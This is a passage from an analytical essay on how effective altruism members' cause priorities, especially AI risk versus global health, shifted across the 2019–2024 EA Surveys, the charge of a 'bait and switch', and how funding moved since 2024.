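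Moss accepted that dividing longtermism's support by its funding advantage of three or four to one would put global health and other neartermist causes ahead on nearly every measure. But he doubted that influence rises in proportion to money. Returns probably diminish quickly, much meta funding isn't spent on changing members' priorities, and respected people and organisations can influence others without large budgets. Both of them may be partly right, because funding for career advice, fellowships and conferences could work through persuasion and selection at once, by exposing people to arguments about AI and creating the jobs that make them highly engaged.

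### The charge of "bait and switch"

Some published critics attribute the gap between newcomers and the core to a deliberate strategy. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* (2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that the movement's founders planned from the beginning to attract people with global poverty and then steer them toward AI risk. Gleiberman had similarly argued in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that the longtermist agenda had been "hidden in plain sight". He claimed that the movement had always discussed poverty with the public and new recruits, and existential risk within the core.

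*The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) described longtermism as an outgrowth of a movement that originally focused on poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. In Crary's account the movement changed direction, whereas in Gleiberman's the main change was in what the public could see.

Weiss-Blatt's article quotes several people who wanted to keep AI risk out of the movement's public messaging. In 2011 an anonymous forum user, whom Weiss-Blatt identifies as an influential figure in Giving What We Can, recommended that the forerunner of 80,000 Hours talk publicly about saving lives and let dedicated members hear about existential risk. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an AI safety institute, also thought that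 aid to Africa made a better public face for the movement.

These quotations are good evidence that some influential people favoured concealment, or at least tactful silence, but weaker evidence that the founders shared a plan. Alexander and Yudkowsky were not running the movement's main outreach organisations, and much of the discussion took place on forums that anyone could read. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. This pattern could equally be the result of a recruitment strategy or of people honestly changing their minds.

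Defenders have offered this second reading in reply to Gleiberman. One argued that the movement began with no fixed cause and that longtermist causes gradually emerged from open discussion as the best ones. Another acknowledged an ambiguity but thought it unavoidable, because "do the most good" leads to malaria nets under some assumptions and to AI safety under others.

People inside the movement worried about misleading newcomers well before these critics wrote. A 2019 guide for local organisers warned that someone who came for evidence-based poverty work might feel misled at an event about speculative research, and advised mentioning a range of causes early on. Todd said that 80,000 Hours had stopped leading with global health and climate change and begun to state its real priorities directly, partly to avoid seeming to run a "bait and switch". Critics can fairly read this as an admission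 that the earlier approach was misleading, though it also shows that at least one major organisation had moved away from that approach by 2020.

According to *EA is more than longtermism*, global health and development had accounted for the majority of Open Philanthropy's spending since 2012. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that poverty was only ever a recruiting device. But a newcomer who joined to work on poverty could still complain that the people running the events and giving career advice mostly wanted to talk about AI.

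## What the 2022 and 2024 surveys added

Global poverty lost its clear lead in the 2022 survey, which ran in November and December. About 3,000 people rated each cause. According to Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* report, poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind. Among highly engaged respondents (engagement levels 4 and 5), AI risk had the highest average rating.

Elsey and Moss also compared causes in pairs, without assuming that the steps on the rating scale are equal. For any two causes, a respondent scores 1 if they rated the first higher, 0.5 if they rated both the same and 0 if they rated the first lower. The average across respondents is the "probability of superiority". A value of 0.5 means neither cause is ahead, and 0.67 means about twice as many people favour the first as the second. Poverty, AI risk and biosecurity all scored close to 0.5 against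 one another, so the whole sample was nearly evenly divided between them. Highly engaged respondents put AI risk and biosecurity ahead of poverty. Less engaged respondents put climate change ahead of most causes other than poverty.

The 2020 model included only engagement and gender. Elsey and Moss also accounted for age, ethnicity, student status, living in the United States and the year a person joined EA. Younger, male and white respondents leaned more toward longtermist causes, but high engagement still tended to have the largest association with ratings.

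### Counting each person once

The 2022 report included a new count that avoids vote splitting. For each respondent, Elsey and Moss identified the cause or causes rated highest. A cause rated 4 counted as a top cause if the respondent gave no 5s.

Many respondents had ties. Elsey and Moss found that 63.6% gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause and 46.8% gave it to at least one neartermist cause. These figures add up to more than 100% because about 26% did both. Removing the overlap leaves 37.6% who put a longtermist cause first but no neartermist one, and 21.0% who did the reverse. The remaining 16% or so put neither kind first. The split depended heavily on engagement:

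| Highest rating went to | All | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longtermist cause, no neartermist one | 37.6% | 47% | 26% |
| A neartermist cause, no longtermist one | 21.0% | 13% | 31% |
| Both or neither | about 41% | about 40% | about 43% |

Elsey and Moss described the 37.6% as people who put "only" a longtermist cause first, but some of them must have rated a cause outside both groups just as highly. Animal welfare, climate change, cause prioritisation and movement building all counted as "other", so a person who gave 5s to AI risk and animal welfare was counted as longtermist only.

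The grouping probably favours the longtermist side somewhat, because that side had five entries on the list and the neartermist side had three, one of which was the unpopular cause of mental health. Earlier factor analyses had placed climate change with the neartermist causes, and moving it back would raise the neartermist count, especially among the less engaged. The longtermist lead of 37.6% to 21.0% is large enough that it might well remain after such a change, but its exact size depends on which causes are listed and how they are grouped.

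### The effect of a more engaged sample

Highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Since they favour longtermist causes, the averages would have shifted even if nobody had changed their mind. Readers can estimate this composition effect from the figures in the table.

The overall figure is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size. For 2022:

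0.55 × 47% + 0.45 × 26% ≈ 37.6%

If the views within each group stay as they were in 2022 but the mix goes back to that of 2019, the result is:

0.44 × 47% + 0.56 × 26% ≈ 35.2%

The change in the mix thus accounts for a little over 2 percentage points, because the engaged share grew by 11 points and the gap between the groups was 21 points (0.11 × 21 ≈ 2.3). The same calculation for the neartermist side gives 23% with the 2019 mix, against 21% in 2022. The measure was new in the 2022 report, so without a 2019 figure we can't tell what fraction of the total change those 2 points represent.

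Moss pointed out in the comments that support for AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security had risen among both the more and the less engaged since 2019, which is better evidence that something besides the mix of the two groups was changing. The groups are broad, though, and a shift from engagement level 4 to level 5 would not show up in the calculation.

Nor would departures, which can make a group look more longtermist although everyone still in it has kept the same opinion.

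Following individuals from one survey to the next would be a more direct test. The survey team did this for political views, matching people by login or email address, but found only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. Some of the rest may have left the movement, but others may have skipped the survey or used a different address. A similar comparison by cause could at least show whether people who favoured global poverty in 2022 were more likely to be missing from the 2024 data.

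### The 2024 results

The 2024 survey was much smaller, with about 1,850 people rating each cause. By then, respondents rated AI risk about as highly as global health and poverty. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary for Rethink Priorities, reports that about 70% of respondents rated each of the two a top or near-top priority. Slightly more respondents rated AI risk a top priority (35%) than global health and poverty (30%).

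Biosecurity came next, with 62% rating it a top or near-top priority but only 15% giving it the highest rating. Animal welfare joined the leading causes for the first time. More respondents (21%) gave it the highest rating than gave it to biosecurity, but more also rated it low, so its average was lower.

Only AI risk and animal welfare had gained support since 2022. Highly engaged respondents again rated both higher than less engaged respondents did, and they rated climate change and global health and poverty lower.

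Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad areas. They gave an average of 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes focused on humans, 24.3% to near-term causes focused on animals and 10.0% to everything else. These add up to about 106% because each average includes only the respondents who answered for that area. Scaled to 100%, longtermist causes would get about 33% and near-term human causes about 35%.

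Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The overall averages imply that about 57% of the people answering were highly engaged, which continues the trend of earlier years. The near tie in 2024 is partly a result of who took the survey. With the 2019 mix of engagement levels, near-term human causes would have led by about 5 points instead of less than 2.

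An earlier, smaller poll ranked the causes differently because it divided them differently. In this supplementary survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, respondents gave 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk and 16.0% to other existential risks. Global health was the largest single item, but AI risk and the other existential risks together received 39.2%. A commenter noted that farmed and wild animals together received 23.8%, slightly more than AI risk.

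### Conflicting accounts of 2020 to 2022

The survey team has described the trend after 2020 in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Elsey and Moss reported sharp rises for biosecurity and nuclear security between 2020 and 2022. They thought Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine might be responsible, but were unsure because other causes had risen too. Ballan summarises the team's later account, in which support for most causes peaked around 2020 and then fell. The team named the war in Ukraine as one likely reason for that peak.

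Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, seven months after Rethink Priorities published the 2020 results, so it can't have influenced them. According to the later account, events around FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, also reduced funding from 2021 onwards, but FTX collapsed in November 2022. Both explanations would make more sense if the peak had come in 2022, and the later account may have placed it one survey too early.

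This matters most for nuclear security and biosecurity, where it affects whether support appears to have risen or fallen between 2020 and 2022. Support for AI risk rises throughout in both accounts.

### Is the rise of AI risk a rise of longtermism?

In 2022 the survey asked for the first time whether people saw effects on the very long-term future as "the most important consideration" in doing good. About 46% agreed and 37% disagreed.

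The difference between this 46% and the 68.5% who agreed with a statement of longtermism in 2020 doesn't show that support collapsed. The team presented the 2022 statement as a new question, and its wording is demanding. As Moss has also pointed out, someone could care a great deal about future generations without thinking that they matter more than everything else.

The 2024 survey repeated the 2022 statement, which allows a fair comparison. Average agreement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, a very small change, while support for AI risk rose. If the spread of longtermism had driven that rise, biosecurity and nuclear security would probably have gained support after 2022 too, but both lost some. The cause of the rise therefore seems to have been specific to AI.

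The obvious candidate explanation is the progress of AI itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the 2022 survey was still open, and many members came to expect very powerful systems within years. People who expect this can worry about AI without any special concern for the far future. JWS, a commenter on Elsey and Moss's report, objected to the label "longtermist" partly for this reason. JWS argued that longtermism is a reason for choosing causes, not a set of causes. A person might work on nuclear risk because there have been several near misses, or on biosecurity after living through a pandemic. A longtermist might fight poverty because the benefits of economic growth compound over generations. JWS feared that the labels would harden divisions in the movement, and suspected that many objections to "longtermism" were really objections to prioritising AI.

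Moss agreed that people support these causes for various reasons, but defended grouping them because the same people tend to favour them. He also had evidence linking the groups to belief in longtermism. The analysts had calculated each person's average rating of longtermist causes minus their average rating of neartermist ones. This score had a correlation of 0.457 with agreement that the long-term future matters most (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Moss considered that fairly strong for a comparison between a noisy score and a single question. Agreement with the statement statistically accounts for about 21% of the variation in the score (the square of the correlation), so other reasons could also matter a lot. The correlation for AI risk alone could be higher or lower, since the score covers the whole group of causes.

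Willingness to support "low-probability, high-impact interventions" predicted the score about equally well, which fits Moss's view that the two camps differ mainly over which evidence they trust. JWS mentioned alternative labels that draw a similar distinction, including Laura Duffy's "empirical" and "reason-driven" EA. Moss was open to better terms but doubted any would be fully satisfactory.

Answers to the other new questions suggest that AI risk is more closely connected to this outlook than some related causes are. People who agreed with the statement about the long-term future also tended to accept long shots, to be neutral about risk and to think that most future value lies in the experiences of digital minds. Each of these four views was associated with higher ratings of AI risk and lower ratings of global poverty and climate change. The views were much less closely associated with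 ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security, even though both count as longtermist causes.

In 2024 the team stopped sorting individual causes into longtermist and neartermist. When a reader asked why AI risk should count as longtermist if so many people expected a crisis within ten years, Moss replied that the new report didn't classify it as either. He added that people who rated AI risk highly gave the longtermist area almost twice the share of resources that others did, and were more likely to agree with the statement about the long-term future.

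The first of these findings is weak evidence, because the area's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who worried about AI only because of the danger to people alive today would still have put their money there. The second is more convincing, and it is compatible with the small fall in agreement between 2022 and 2024. If news about AI raises everyone's rating of AI risk by half a point, longtermists will still rate it higher than others do, and the correlation will stay the same. Longtermism can therefore help explain who prioritizes AI risk most without explaining why support has grown.

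### Leaders and money since 2024

Todd's comparison of leaders and engaged members in 2019 used one group's ideal portfolio and the other group's top cause. A better comparison was available by 2024, because both groups had divided resources among the same broad areas. The leaders were 25 attendees of a meeting for people who run or fund community-building work, who answered Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*. The last column below shows Moore's (2026) estimate of where money actually went in 2025, from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*.

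| Area | All respondents | Highly engaged | Leaders | Money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes (catastrophic risks for money) | 35.0% | 38.9% | 45.2% | about 30% |
| Near-term, human-focused (global health for money) | 36.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | about 50% |
| Near-term, animal-focused (all animal welfare for money) | 24.3% | 26.1% | 23.8% | about 10% |

Engaged respondents were again closer to the leaders than to less engaged respondents, which supports Todd's original claim. But the leaders were a small group, chosen that year mainly for their knowledge of branding and funding, and the share they gave to longtermist causes ranged from about 25% to 80%.

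The leaders wanted 26.8% of resources to go to AI, about the same as leaders wanted in 2019, while the shares for global health and farmed animals had grown. They were divided on whether to promote AI safety more than other EA ideas, and leaned slightly against doing so. Support for promoting it more had dropped significantly since 2023, although different people had been invited. They strongly agreed that AI safety should bring in many people who aren't interested in effective altruism. If that happens, the EA Survey will miss a growing part of the AI safety field.

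In 2025, funding for animals fell furthest short of what respondents wanted. Catastrophic risks received nearly the share that respondents had given to longtermist causes, and global health received considerably more than respondents had given it. Moore's percentages are rough, and the catastrophic risk category covers more than AI. Total funding was about $2 billion, up from $1.2 billion in 2024, and the share for catastrophic risks had risen from about 20% to 30%.

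Nearly all of that increase came from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It moved about $1 billion, roughly half of it for catastrophic risks. Across all other organisations, the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%, partly because donations through GiveWell more than doubled. The figures therefore reflect the priorities of one organisation and its main donors more than those of the members who answer surveys.

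In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger had spent most of his time at the organization on global health, and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. After several years of half expecting AI progress to slow, he now considered continued rapid progress the default. This is only one person's account, but in it he moves toward AI risk because of what AI systems could do, and he doesn't mention a new view about future generations.

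Funding for global health has continued alongside this growth. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, an increase on its previous commitment. Berger warned that spending on AI might not grow dramatically in 2026, because his staff were spending time building organisations that could use more money later.

Some evidence suggests that funding for AI has grown faster than funding for other longtermist causes. When a reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) asked whether AI was crowding out those causes, its compiler checked Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for the rest. The compiler had also suggested that AI was drawing money away from global health, but withdrew some of the initial conclusions when readers supplied missing data. The smaller Survival and Flourishing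 Fund gave AI about 86% of the $34 million it allocated in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

More money may come from employees of AI companies. Moore noted that many of the people about to become wealthy, including some at Anthropic, had been involved in effective giving for years, but said it was uncertain when they would donate and to what.

The latest ratings are still from 2024, so they do not reflect these changes. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025. The team had planned a smaller interim survey before the next full one. New results are needed to show whether members' priorities have shifted with funding, and how they have responded to the advances in AI since the end of 2024.
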